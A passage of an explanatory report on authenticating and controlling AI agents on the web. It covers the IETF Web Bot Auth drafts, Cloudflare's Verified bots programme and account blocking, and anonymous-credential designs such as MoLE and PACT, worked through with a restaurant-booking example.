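- tracking or assigning a bot's reputation
- distinguishing people from bots that don't take part

The exclusion of programming interfaces matters because agents do much of their work through them. Operators can also sign requests to these interfaces, but the working group isn't writing its standard for that use.

The group was supposed to submit its main standards for approval by the end of April 2026, and advice on running the system by the end of August. All three milestones were still open in early September, and the group had only just adopted its first document. By Rijo's count, it had spent roughly ten months without a draft of its own while companies were already using the protocol.

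Disagreement about the purpose caused part of the delay. At the group's first meeting, on 4 November 2025, three participants objected to the drafts and asked the group to define the problem before a solution, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. One of them, Brian Campbell, suggested mutual TLS as a less demanding method, in which the client presents a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection. Meunier and Major instead put the signature in the request itself, so that it can pass through a proxy to the site behind it. At the same meeting, Hoyland warned that anyone can publish another party's public key at their own address, which creates a risk of impersonation. The current draft addresses this by tying each identification to both an address and a key.

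In slides prepared after the meeting, the IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter*, the group acknowledged that it had no clear view of the scope of its work and planned a requirements document. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, later sorted the possible uses by how much opposition they met:

| Use | Does the site need to know who is behind the bot? | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting excessive traffic | No | Little controversy |
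| Auditing how bots behave | Not always, though many later uses of the audit might need it | No apparent controversy |
| Controlling which bots get access | For lists of named bots, yes; for conditions such as payment, not necessarily | Disputed |
| Showing bots different content | Usually | Likely to be controversial without the bot's consent |

The participants thus broadly accepted logging but disagreed about refusal. Opponents fear that sites will eventually require every bot to authenticate, which would make it harder to introduce a new one and could concentrate the market in companies that sites already know. Some also object that sites could interfere with a person's choice of tools, including accessibility software and agents. Supporters think sites need better ways to refuse bots because AI has brought them so much automated traffic. Nottingham points out that some bots already have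 more power than the sites they visit, so stronger controls would not always favour the more powerful side.

The digital-rights group EFF has made a related objection to IETF proposals that affect automated access, arguing that they would give site operators "veto power" over archiving, investigations and research meant to hold governments accountable. A journalist collecting a company's prices may have good reason not to identify themselves to that company. But a regulator wants an agent committing fraud to be identifiable, and a signature doesn't show whether an agent is being used for journalism or fraud.

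Some participants are working on a design that would let a bot prove it is acceptable without revealing which bot it is. The group scheduled 40 minutes each for this design and Web Bot Auth at its July 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026).

### A card with the operator's details

A key directory tells a site almost nothing about the agent. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a *signature agent card*, a file in which the operator describes its agent in a form software can read. The booking company might fill it in like this:

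| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | Table Booker |
| Contact | The support team's email address |
| Trigger | A user's request, as opposed to automatic crawling |
| robots.txt | The instructions the agent obeys |
| Expected traffic | An average of 10 requests a second, with a maximum of 100 |
| Network addresses | A link to a list |

When an honest company's agent malfunctions, a contact address could save a lot of time, because the restaurant could write to the company directly instead of first asking a cloud provider to pass on the complaint. But almost every field on the card is optional, and none of the proposed fields is for a registered company name, postal address or country. An operator planning fraud could therefore fill in the whole card without identifying anyone a regulator could penalise.

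The same proposal describes a *registry*, a list of addresses where sites can find cards. Anyone can run one, even as a text file on a public server. A site would choose which registries to trust and could use them to discover new agents before those agents send their first request. Registry operators could also send signed notices when they add or remove an entry, and the site would fetch the list again to confirm the change.

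These notices might partly make up for the lack of revocation. A restaurant that admits only listed agents could stop accepting booker.example soon after the registry removes it, even while the stolen key remains in the restaurant's stored directory. The honest company would also lose access until the registry restored its entry.

Whether a registry meets the third condition depends on who runs it. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious actors may enter properties that do not belong to them, and they require sites to verify any signatures present. A valid signature can show that an agent controls a key, but not that the company on its card exists. A registry operator could check company records before listing anyone, and Cloudflare already reviews the agents it lists in its own programme. A government could require agents to join a registry that identifies their operators. Sites that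 refused all unlisted agents would then have the strongest means of tracing agents to their operators, but new operators would face the barrier that critics in the working group fear.

### Who signs now

Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six used browser-like User-Agent strings and home or local network addresses, so their traffic resembled that of a person using Chrome. The index covers 2025, and several large companies have adopted signatures since. Rijo lists Vercel, Shopify and Stytch among the companies that have added support, and payment networks have built on the same protocol.

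Google signs some of the requests from Google-Agent, the name that agents on its infrastructure use when they visit websites. It added instructions for checking these signatures on 4 May 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* still recommends the older checks as well, because the draft may change and Google is evaluating the effects on the web.

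Google also suggests that a site needing to respond quickly can answer first and check the signature afterwards, then apply any penalty to the caller's later requests. This may be fine for a page of opening hours, but a restaurant that handles bookings this way will have already taken the reservation by the time it learns that the signature is false.

In an October 2026 interview, Google's Gary Illyes estimated that setting up a script to pass as Google's crawler would take "probably 30 seconds", as Rijo (2026) reports in *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*. That estimate suggests how much signatures could improve on the old methods, but Illyes considers the network addresses that companies publish the most valuable check at present.

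Meta appears to have started signing requests more recently. From around 12 October 2026, Jérôme Segura of the bot-detection company DataDome noticed signatures on requests from Muse, Meta's personal agent, and from one of Meta's crawlers. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta had not announced the change and that Segura saw relatively few signed requests. Muse previously browsed and shopped from cloud servers without identifying itself. Segura therefore still recommends detecting Meta's traffic by the technical characteristics of the client.

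When an operator signs only some of its agents' requests, sites are less able to refuse impostors. Large companies might expect this protection more than any other benefit of the protocol. A restaurant that wants visits from Google's agents cannot reject every unsigned request labelled Google-Agent, because some are genuine. Unless the restaurant also checks the network address, a forger can get through by copying the name and omitting the signature. Once Google signs every request, a site could safely reject unsigned requests with Google's label, but the forger could still pose as an agent whose operator doesn't sign, or as a person with a browser.

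## Cloudflare's programme for verified bots and agents

A valid signature reliably identifies a website's caller, but the website still has to decide whether to let that caller in. The restaurant has never heard of booker.example and doesn't know how its agent behaves elsewhere. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity systems in general can identify a caller but can't determine whether a site should let it in.

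If the restaurant uses Cloudflare, it can rely on Cloudflare's review of bots and agents. Cloudflare lists the ones it approves as Verified and lets each customer choose which of them to admit.

### From application to listing

Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, updated on 1 July 2026, sets two requirements for approval. The first is that an agent identify itself honestly, which it can do with a Web Bot Auth signature, with a published list of network addresses and a stable User-Agent string, or with reverse DNS. A Verified agent therefore doesn't have to sign its requests, so a site that wants signatures as evidence has to find out which method the agent uses.

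The second requirement is non-abusive behaviour. The agent must obey robots.txt, keep to a reasonable rate of requests, and have no record of attacking sites or evading their owners' preferences. Cloudflare can judge this well because it sees the same agent at many websites. But these are mostly standards for crawlers. An agent that made forty false bookings at a normal speed, on pages that robots.txt allows, would not clearly break any of them.

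To apply, the four-person company would fill in a form in Cloudflare's dashboard and wait for a review. An accepted agent appears in BotBase, Cloudflare's catalogue of bots, and in a public directory on Cloudflare Radar. According to a later version of Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, the dashboard doesn't show why Cloudflare rejected an agent, so the applicant has to ask customer support.

Small operators may find it harder to qualify. Agent Community, a website that criticises the programme, reports that applicants must reach a minimum volume of traffic. It adds that Cloudflare removes agents when their traffic stops and relists them when it resumes. Its account uses the categories from before July 2026, so the thresholds may have changed.

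Neither set of requirements mentions a registered company name, a postal address or a country where someone could sue the operator. Cloudflare probably knows more about applicants than it publishes, because they apply through a Cloudflare account. A regulator could ask Cloudflare for those details. The restaurant would have only the directory entry, which might give only a product name and a domain.

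Cloudflare removes a service from its allowlist if the operator breaches the validation requirements. Some of the breaches it gives as examples involve dishonesty, such as traffic that doesn't match the purpose the operator disclosed. Others could happen to an honest company, such as an attacker taking over its network addresses. Removal still makes sense in that case, because sites would otherwise keep admitting the attacker. But the company would lose its status with all of Cloudflare's customers at once, and the policy doesn't mention a warning or an appeal.

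### From a listing to a decision on access

When the booking agent's request arrives, Cloudflare's proxy checks the signature and looks up the signer. BotBase uses eleven labels for what a bot does, including Search, Training, Agent (visiting pages on a person's behalf) and Transact (checkouts and other transactions). The proxy then applies the policy the restaurant has chosen.

A site can still block a Verified bot. Cloudflare's default settings used to leave Verified bots alone on every plan, but the company's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that all customers could now manage Search, Agent and Training bots separately. Transact has no such setting, so a restaurant that wants agents to read its menu but not to book would have to write its own rule for the booking page.

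Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced further controls for personal agents in November. AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026) lists three choices for each supported agent: allow it, block it, or block it only on pages with advertisements. Cloudflare's *Custom rules* also describes some less precise tools.

| Control | Effect | Who can use it |
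|---|---|---|
| Search, Agent and Training settings | Admit or block each kind of bot | All customers |
| AI Labyrinth | Sends crawlers that disregard a site's rules into a maze of generated pages | All customers |
| Settings for individual personal agents | Allow, block, or block only on pages with ads | Site owners, for agents that Cloudflare supports |
| Custom rules | Combine signals such as a bot score and a bot's category | Customers who write their own rules; some signals need an Enterprise plan |
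| Rule on a Hashed User ID | Blocks one account | Enterprise customers with Bot Management |

These tools meet the fourth condition, the power to refuse, better than anything a small restaurant could build, but they don't meet the first. An agent that signs nothing and behaves like a person's browser has no entry in BotBase, so Cloudflare must fall back on detection.

### Agents that anyone can direct

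Cloudflare originally designed its list for bots that work for one company. OpenAI's crawler GPTBot, for example, fetches pages for OpenAI. Remote browsers don't fit this description, because their customers decide where they go and what they do there. In August 2025, Cloudflare created a separate category for them, called *signed agents*. Lee, in *The age of agents*, gave three requirements:

- End users generally direct the agent, instead of a single company.
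- The platform it runs on signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and Cloudflare validates the signatures.
- The agent complies with Cloudflare's policy for signed agents.

The first group consisted of ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare also listed its own remote browser, Browser Rendering.

Cloudflare's Browser Rendering product did not qualify as a Verified bot, because customers direct it. URL Scanner runs on Browser Rendering but did qualify, because Cloudflare's Radar team directs all of its traffic and gives it a separate signature. The same browser software could therefore belong to either category, depending on who directed it.

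On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare merged the two categories by making signed agents Verified, and added a label to record the difference. *Direct* means only one narrow operator can send requests as that bot, and *Intermediary* means many end users can operate it. The older field for signed agents still exists in customers' rules, but now refers to Verified agents with the Intermediary label, according to Cloudflare's *bot management variables*.

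The merger simplified the list but made the Verified label less useful for determining who is responsible for a bot's actions. The listed operator of a Direct bot normally chooses its actions, while the operator of an Intermediary runs software that follows someone else's instructions. A site may therefore trust an operator without trusting everyone who uses its service, a problem Cloudflare calls *transitive trust*.

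Browserbase went further when it adopted Web Bot Auth, writing that it could now "assert the good intentions of our customer's agents". A signature can't establish good intentions, because a customer can give a signed browser dishonest instructions.

### One dishonest user among many

Blocking an agent that many people share is expensive because the website also loses business from honest users. Suppose a popular assistant brings the restaurant 400 honest bookings a month, each worth $20 in profit, but one of its users also makes 40 false bookings, which cost $150 each. If the restaurant blocks the assistant, it saves $6,000 but loses $8,000, so it would do better to tolerate the fraud. If it could block only the dishonest user, it would save the $6,000 and keep the other customers.

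On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare took up this problem in a position paper by Bryan Becker. Rijo reports that the paper lists 14 problems that agents create for websites and focuses on personal agents that run on remote computers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Sites could once refuse VPN users and ask them to switch the VPN off. Cloudflare argues that this stops working when most traffic comes from agents, though the paper doesn't give their current share.

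Under the paper's main rule, the *Intermediation Principle*, the business relationship between a user and a site, and everyone's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". If the restaurant has banned a guest for missing bookings, the ban should still apply when an assistant makes the request, and a regular guest should keep any privileges. The agent and its operator must also be accountable, because an agent can work around the clock and do many things in parallel.

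This goal is sensible, but it only preserves an existing relationship. If the restaurant takes bookings from anyone who types in a name, a banned guest can return under a false name, with or without an agent.

The paper also sets out a four-level scale of user identity, which lets a site ask for more identification when more is at stake. The restaurant has little reason to identify someone reading its menu, but it may want an account before it holds a table for twenty on a Saturday night.

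### Blocking an account with a Hashed User ID

The most practical part of Cloudflare's response works with accounts that users already have. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)* describes the *Hashed User ID*, a code that stands for one account at one site. Cloudflare computes it from the username. Suppose the restaurant belongs to a chain whose customers log in to book:

1. A customer gives an assistant the login details, and the assistant logs in to the chain's website.
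2. Cloudflare's proxy handles the login and turns the username into a code that doesn't reveal the name.
3. The account keeps the same code whether the customer uses a telephone, a laptop or an assistant.
4. After forty false bookings, the chain blocks that code. Other customers can still use the same assistant.

The assistant's operator doesn't have to cooperate, because the code comes from the site's own login. That makes the method much easier to introduce than a new standard for agents. Relying on the login is also the method's main weakness, because a restaurant that lets guests book without an account has no username to hash, and a banned customer who opens a second account gets a second code.

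The code differs from site to site, which protects privacy but also prevents two restaurant chains from comparing codes to discover that the same person cheated both. To identify a common offender, chains need another identifier or help from the assistant's operator.

An account can also point to the wrong person. AiSeek describes a case in which an attacker uses a personal agent on someone else's account. A block would stop the attacker, but the account's owner would be a victim. Cloudflare's login and sign-up records now name any personal agent involved, and analysts can see whether an agent is new to an account, which might help them spot a theft. These records don't prove that the owner authorised the agent, as a signed delegation token could.

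The Hashed User ID is also an optional feature in early access, available only to Enterprise customers who have Cloudflare's Bot Management product, so a small restaurant is unlikely to have it.

### What the site can trace and what the operator can trace

Cloudflare is also experimenting with having operators tell sites about end users through the Forwarded header, a line that proxies can use to pass on a visitor's network address. This might work for guests without accounts, but the site would have to trust what the operator sent, and the operator would have to decide how much customer information to disclose.

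In the booking example, the evidence divides roughly as follows:

| Question | The restaurant chain | The assistant's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent service sent the request? | Yes, from the signature or network address | Yes |
| Which account at the restaurant did it use? | Yes, if the user logged in | Perhaps, from the agent's history |
| Which of the assistant's customers gave the instruction? | No, unless the operator passes it on | Yes, if it kept the records |
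| Did the customer ask for false bookings, or did the agent malfunction? | No | Often, from the instructions and the agent's log |
| Did the same customer cheat other restaurants? | No | Yes, if it searches its records |

The fourth question matters a lot for penalties. Forty identical bookings look the same to the restaurant whether a fraudster ordered them or an agent got stuck in a loop. Only the operator is likely to know which happened, and it has a stake in the answer because a malfunction would put more of the blame on its software.

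Site owners can add Cloudflare's fraud signals to the logs they export. The site determines whether those logs still exist when somebody discovers the harm, so Cloudflare only partly controls whether the fifth condition is met.

Cloudflare wants to turn the broader ideas into open standards through a *Trusted Agent Delegation* coalition. Rijo reports that the coalition will take its work to the IETF but that its members are unnamed. The makers of large assistants may or may not have joined, so it is hard to predict whether sites will ever receive the information. The Web Bot Auth working group's charter excludes authenticating an agent's user, so the coalition would need a different group or a new charter.

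*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes related work already under way at the IETF, whose San Francisco meeting had separate sessions on login standards, the identity of running software, and the delegation and traceability of agents. Flanagan also asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. The Hashed User ID is one fairly cautious answer, since each site learns only about its own accounts. An identifier that followed a person between sites would help investigators more, but it would also let sites build a record of everything that person's assistant does.

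### How other companies divide the work

Akamai, another large CDN, sorts AI traffic into training crawlers, search crawlers and fetchers, according to CHEQ's *Some machines come to Black Friday to buy. Some come to lie*. CHEQ, which sells its own protection against bots, considers these almost the same as Cloudflare's three groups. They may differ slightly, because "fetcher" is a better description of a program that reads a menu than of one that books a table. Agreement on broad categories would help an operator that deals with both companies, but neither company would have to accept the other's decisions about particular agents.

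Google instead gives site owners guidance on confirming that a request really comes from one of its agents, and each owner then decides whether to trust Google. This works because nearly every site owner has heard of Google, but it would do little for a lesser-known operator such as booker.example.

Amazon signs requests from agents that other companies run on its Bedrock AgentCore service, so a site that trusts the signature is relying on Amazon's choice of customers. The site would at least learn from Cloudflare's Intermediary label that many different people could be using such a service.

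These differences affect where a regulator would send a request for information. Google can answer for its own agent. Amazon would have to identify a customer, who might then have to identify a user. Cloudflare may be able to identify the operator that applied for Verified status, but it has no particular reason to know who the operator's customers are.

### Objections to a private gatekeeper

Agent Community accepts that Cloudflare's programme works as quality control for paying customers, but argues that it is gatekeeping for the rest of the web. Anyone can use the signing protocol, but Cloudflare, a private company, decides which signers get the status that many sites will recognise. Nottingham recorded a similar fear in the IETF discussions.

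Bright Data's *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many* objects more broadly that public data must remain public and that restrictions will hurt the creators they are meant to protect. Bright Data sells access to data collected from the web, so it loses business when sites block automated visitors. That interest doesn't make its argument wrong, but serving even a public page to thousands of bots can be expensive for the site.

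Cloudflare answers that site owners make the decisions, using its tools to see who is visiting, choose who gets in and charge for access. It also makes its directory public and supports open standards that other companies can use.

That answer is good on blocking, because two Cloudflare customers can treat the same agent in opposite ways, but it is weaker on listing. A restaurant owner who chooses a setting for agents relies on Cloudflare to decide what counts as an agent, and few owners will investigate a company that Cloudflare has rejected. Cloudflare also reserves the right to change a bot's category if the bot's behaviour or public documentation doesn't match its application.

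Large operators may have more influence over the categories than small ones. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced an "Accountable" designation as part of a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, which lets sites stay visible in search while refusing the use of their content for AI training. Site owners may benefit from this, but Cloudflare seems unlikely to negotiate a shared model with the four-person booking company, which can contact it through a submission form and a support address.

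### What a regulator would gain and lose

A regulator could reach many sites through Cloudflare. Cloudflare Radar tracks traffic across roughly a fifth of all websites, according to WorkOS, which sells login software. If a regulator found that an operator was running fraudulent agents, it could ask Cloudflare to remove the operator from the directory. If Cloudflare did so, every customer that admits only Verified agents would stop admitting that operator's agents.

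Delisting would affect less than a fifth of websites, because it removes a status and leaves each site to decide how to treat unlisted agents. If half of Cloudflare's customers refused them, delisting would close about a tenth of websites to the operator. The operator could still visit the others, or stop signing its requests and try to pass as a person. A network-wide block would cover more sites, but it would override the choice Cloudflare promises site owners.

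A regulator that relied on the programme would also be using a procedure that Cloudflare designed for its own customers. When a public authority bans a business, the business can usually demand reasons and challenge the decision in court. An operator that Cloudflare rejects may first have to ask its support team what it did wrong. If Cloudflare's decision determined access to a fifth of websites, the law would need to require notice, reasons and an independent appeal, with an exception for emergencies such as a stolen key. Otherwise an agency could avoid the limits on its own powers by informally pressuring Cloudflare.

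Cloudflare's commercial interests don't always match a regulator's goals. It sells both protection against unwanted bots and services that help agents find and use websites. Its *Building an open Agentic Internet* warns that companies not measurably visible to their customers' agents are "effectively offline". Cloudflare's own remote browser has appeared on the list alongside Browserbase and Anchor Browser, so Cloudflare judges companies it competes with. None of this shows that it has treated a competitor unfairly, but an outside auditor would have to be able to check whether it has.

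The larger mismatch is over what counts as abuse. Cloudflare argues that sites need to know about intent and behaviour, since there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". But the behaviour its second bar covers is mostly towards the website, namely obeying its instructions, limiting the load and respecting its owner's preferences. An agent that pays a bulk email company to send scams to strangers could meet all of these requirements. To act on such harm, a regulator would have to give Cloudflare a different standard and a source of complaints from people who never visited the website.

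## Anonymous credentials: refusing agents without naming them

A restaurant can limit how many tables an agent books without knowing whose agent it is, as long as it can check that the agent belongs to a group it trusts and hasn't used up its allowance. An *anonymous credential* can prove both without showing which member of the group is calling.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies this idea to automated web clients, as an alternative to named signatures such as Web Bot Auth. Rescorla and Barnes published the current draft for discussion on 19 July 2026, and warn that it has not yet had significant security analysis. Most of its terms and components come from *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (2026) by Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, who work at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare. Meunier is also an author of Web Bot Auth.

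### From registration to a credential

The design adds two roles. An *anchor* checks operators and vouches for them. A *moderator* controls access to a site, and can be the restaurant's own server or a company that works for it. The booking company's agent would go through five steps:

1. **Registration.** The company applies to an anchor, which publishes its conditions. It might require applicants to be a registered corporation, hold a domain name or pay $100.
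2. **Endorsement.** The anchor gives the agent a signed statement that it meets the conditions. The agent can use this endorsement with any number of moderators.
3. **Proof.** On its first visit to restaurant.example, the agent keeps the endorsement to itself, because the restaurant and the anchor could otherwise compare copies. It sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the agent holds a valid endorsement from that anchor.
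4. **Check for reuse.** The proof contains a *nullifier*, a code that depends on the restaurant's domain and the current time window. If the agent tries to redeem the same endorsement twice in one window, the same code appears and the restaurant refuses. Another restaurant would see a different code, so the two can't match their visitors.
5. **Credential.** The restaurant issues a credential with a usage limit, which the agent presents on later visits.

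The agent could skip the credential and send a fresh zero-knowledge proof with every request, but these proofs take far more computing and bandwidth than presenting a credential. With a credential, one proof is enough for many presentations.

The credential has to let a site cut off an abusive client as well as count its requests. Privacy Pass, an older system of anonymous tokens, issues them in batches. Cloudflare points out that if a client receives 100 tokens and turns abusive after using the first, nobody can cancel the other 99. Rescorla and Barnes instead use Anonymous Credit Tokens, which hold a hidden balance. Each presentation uses up the credential, and the moderator normally returns an updated one. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) says that a site can end a session by declining to return the updated credential. Schlesinger reported in *Anonymous Credit Tokens* that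 Cloudflare and Google were exploring these tokens to limit AI agents' requests.

Some details of the MoLE protocols still need fixing. Rescorla and Barnes noticed that the nullifier doesn't appear to include the moderator's identity, which could prevent an agent from using one endorsement at several sites.

### One bad agent among a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people each register one booking agent with the same anchor, for $100. The restaurant accepts the anchor and allows each credential three bookings per one-week window. One of the agents tries to book forty tables for guests who will never come.

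If this agent gives itself away, for example by flooding the booking page with requests, the restaurant can keep the agent's credential. The agent can't redeem its endorsement again that week, so the restaurant has shut it out without learning whose it is. The other 999 agents carry on as before. But the following week the agent can redeem the same endorsement, and the restaurant won't recognise the agent.

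False bookings are harder to deal with, because they look normal until Friday evening. By then the restaurant has already returned the updated credential and cannot take it back. The limit still helps, because the agent would need 14 weeks to make its forty bookings, or 14 endorsements to make them all in one week. At $100 each, the endorsements would cost $1,400, which would put off a prankster but perhaps not a competitor who wants to inflict $6,000 of losses at $150 a table.

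| Question | The restaurant | The anchor | Both, with their records combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an approved agent make this booking? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who are the 1,000 approved operators? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which of them made this false booking? | No | No | No |
| Did one agent make all three of this week's false bookings? | No | No | No |
| Did the same agent cheat another restaurant? | No | No | No |

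The restaurant can stop accepting the anchor, but that also turns away 999 honest agents. One cheat with one endorsement costs it at most $450 a week. At $20 profit per booking, dropping the anchor would save money only if the honest agents together made fewer than 23 bookings a week. The restaurant could also cut the limit to one booking a week, but only for all 1,000 agents, since it can't tell them apart.

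The anchor can expel a member or decline to renew an endorsement. It has the names, and perhaps the payment records, but someone would have to tell it which member to expel. Schlesinger and colleagues require the anchor's records and the moderator's records to stay unlinkable even if the two collude. A court order to both would therefore produce a list of 1,000 operators and a list of bookings, with nothing to connect them.

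An investigator might still find the cheat through older kinds of evidence, such as the network address. Rescorla and Barnes expect sites to keep using such evidence, and Schlesinger and colleagues leave network addresses and timing to other protections. The credential itself adds no evidence of who the operator is, so an operator that also hides its address would be very hard to find.

### Refusal without a trace

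Rescorla and Barnes list what their design can and can't do for a site:

| Use | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Limiting the requests of a single bot | Yes |
| Admitting only bots that meet a condition or take part in a scheme, such as payment | Yes |
| Telling bots from people, or showing them different content | Possibly, if some anchors vouch only for bots |
| Lists of particular bots to admit or refuse | No, except roughly, through many specialised anchors |
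| Auditing how a bot behaves | No |
| Authenticating services that work for the site | No |

These gaps are deliberate, so that sites can't easily discriminate against individual bots. They also mean that a site can refuse an agent but can't trace what it did. A restaurant that verifies signatures can block booker.example and search its log for everything booker.example did. With anonymous credentials it can still refuse visits, but its log will show only separate visits by approved agents it can't identify.

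Anonymous credentials may even give a site more power to refuse agents than named signatures do. A site could stop banned agents from passing as people by demanding a named signature from everyone, but few people would agree to identify themselves to read a menu. It could more reasonably ask everyone for an anonymous credential. An agent posing as a person would then need one too, and would be subject to the same limit.

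If people and agents hold the same kind of credential, the site can't tell which of them is calling, which makes a rule meant only for agents harder to enforce. Schlesinger and colleagues allow for separate anchors for agents, which would let the site recognize any agent that uses them as an agent. An agent that borrowed a person's credential would still look like that person.

### Private Access Control Tokens

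Asking every visitor for a credential only works if browsers can supply one. On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced *Private Access Control Tokens* (PACT), a plan for this that it is developing with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. The announcement, in Pipeline's *Cloudflare Collaborates With Leading Browsers*, describes how sites with strong knowledge of a visitor's "personhood" would issue tokens that help that visitor on other sites.

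In Mozilla's (2026) broader account, an anchor can be any site that can confirm a visitor has something scarce, such as a paid subscription, a verified telephone number or an account in good standing. For example, a VPN company could vouch for its subscribers, so that a site could limit each one separately instead of blocking them all. The browser would collect endorsements during ordinary browsing and exchange them for credentials in the background. A visitor without credentials would face a CAPTCHA or a login page, much as today.

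An agent could enter this system with its user's credential, in which case the user loses access if the agent misbehaves. Alternatively, the agent's operator could run an anchor and vouch for all its agents, and each site would decide whether to accept that anchor. Relying on the user's credential gives people a reason to control their agents, but the only penalty is losing access. If an agent cheats a restaurant, for example, its user can't book there for a while but doesn't have to compensate anyone.

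PACT is still a plan. Trouton (2025) presented it in December 2025 to a fraud-prevention group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes browser standards. In May 2026, Schlesinger (2026) reported that participants in a workshop would seek wider feedback at the IETF's meeting in Vienna. The MoLE drafts followed on 6 July. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*, found nothing in operation at the end of July, and The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reported that the partners had announced no timetable. The IETF has created a mailing list for MoLE outside its working groups.

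MoLE hides which anchor vouched for a visitor, so a site can't easily notice when an anchor approves anybody who asks. This gap matters a lot for enforcement. Mozilla suggests that each visitor supply an encrypted record of its anchor. Several parties could then jointly combine these records into a score for each anchor without reading any single record. The MoLE draft's section on this feedback is still a placeholder.

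### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare argues that an access control system can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. The web today is mostly decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked client can return under a new identity with its reputation intact. Logging in with an account from another company makes people accountable, but also lets that company see which sites they log in to. Cloudflare thinks a system that is both anonymous and accountable probably needs governance. The nearest precedent it cites is the website certificate system, in which common policies and public logs constrain the issuing authorities.

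The argument depends on what "accountable" means. If it means that an abusive client loses access, MoLE offers some decentralisation, some privacy and some accountability. Cloudflare hopes for the same combination, calling decentralisation mandatory on the open web while still wanting credentials to be private and accountable. Under that definition, the conflict is a matter of degree, and Schlesinger and colleagues give a formula for it. A malicious user who can make *X* requests before losing a credential, and who holds *E* endorsements, can make *X* × *E* requests in total. If the restaurant accepts one anchor and a cheat has one endorsement, the cheat gets three bookings a week. If it accepts ten anchors and the cheat qualifies with all of them, the cheat gets thirty.

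Accepting several anchors also weakens the first check on a new visitor. When the proof hides which anchor a visitor used, the moderator must give every newcomer the same starting allowance. Mozilla says that in practice this is the allowance suited to the weakest anchor. A restaurant could accept only one strict anchor, but that would reveal which anchor each visitor used and let that anchor decide who can book.

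If "accountable" means that a victim can find out who caused the harm, the design fails, however well the anchors are governed. Other cryptographic designs do allow tracing. In a group signature, a member signs anonymously on behalf of a group, but a designated manager can reveal who signed. The intermediary that Chan, Wei and colleagues proposed could likewise hide an operator's name from the restaurant but disclose it to a court when an investigation required it. Operators would have to trust whoever held this power to refuse improper requests, because that party could identify every member. Cloudflare's three-way choice is more convincing under this definition of "accountable", because making agents traceable requires their operators to give up some anonymity.

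### The case against names, and its cost

Like EFF, Rescorla and Barnes fear that sites would block bots that act in the public interest, and named identifiers would make this easier. A government site might block a bot that tracks law enforcement activity, a housing or employment site might block one that looks for discrimination, and a shop might block one that compares prices. The fear is realistic because these sites have a direct interest in avoiding scrutiny. Named identifiers would also stop people from fetching web pages anonymously with automated tools.

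Small operators might gain too. A restaurant that keeps a list of named agents will probably start with the ones it has heard of. If the four-person company and a large competitor use the same anchor, the restaurant can't favour the competitor.

However, both companies first have to satisfy an anchor. Rescorla and Barnes want a bot to need only a few credentials for most of the web, which is easiest to arrange with few anchors. They also expect that a large CDN could run an anchor, but that small sites would have trouble doing so because bots wouldn't bother to register with them. The anchor could then be criticized as a private gatekeeper, as Cloudflare has been. A CDN acting as an anchor could refuse an operator outright, though it couldn't follow the operator's agent from site to site. The IETF group's *DRAFT Charter* warned against creating new "choke points" around the identity of clients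 other than browsers.

Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* argues that a site doesn't need to know who its ordinary visitors are, only whether they stay within a reasonable limit. It opposes schemes that require approved hardware or software, because a few manufacturers would then decide who can use the web. Cloudflare concedes that anonymous credentials could also end up restricting access, writing that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties". For example, a site that demanded proof of an Apple or Google account would exclude everybody without one.

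The same protection also covers fraudsters, and Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that some misuse becomes harder to manage. Two clients can pool their allowances by dividing up the sites they visit. Credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries stolen passwords in bulk, is also harder to spot when a site can't connect the attempts.

Mozilla also assumes that bots do harm through volume. That is true of scraping and spam, but an agent could make one fraudulent $50,000 transfer without exceeding any sensible rate limit, so anonymous credentials suit a restaurant's online menu much better than a bank. A bulk email company would still have little reason to turn away a paying agent, and people who received the agent's scams would find no record linking the scams to an operator.

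### Putting a legal condition on the anchor

An anchor could check a legal condition as easily as a private one, and Rescorla and Barnes already give incorporation as an example. A law could require certain services to admit only agents whose anchor had confirmed that the operator was incorporated and carried liability insurance. MoLE lets an agent prove that it received its endorsement within a particular period. If anchors renewed endorsements monthly, an operator whose insurance lapsed could not get new credentials once its endorsement expired. A regulator could get a list of operators from the anchor's files without any website learning their names. No government has such a list today.

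Requiring operators to incorporate would exclude hobbyists and freelance journalists, whom the design is supposed to protect, so the law would need an alternative for individuals, such as insurance alone. Detailed conditions also reduce anonymity. If 1,000 operators were split among 50 anchors by country and amount of insurance cover, each would be hidden in a group of 20 on average, unless the proof also concealed the anchor.

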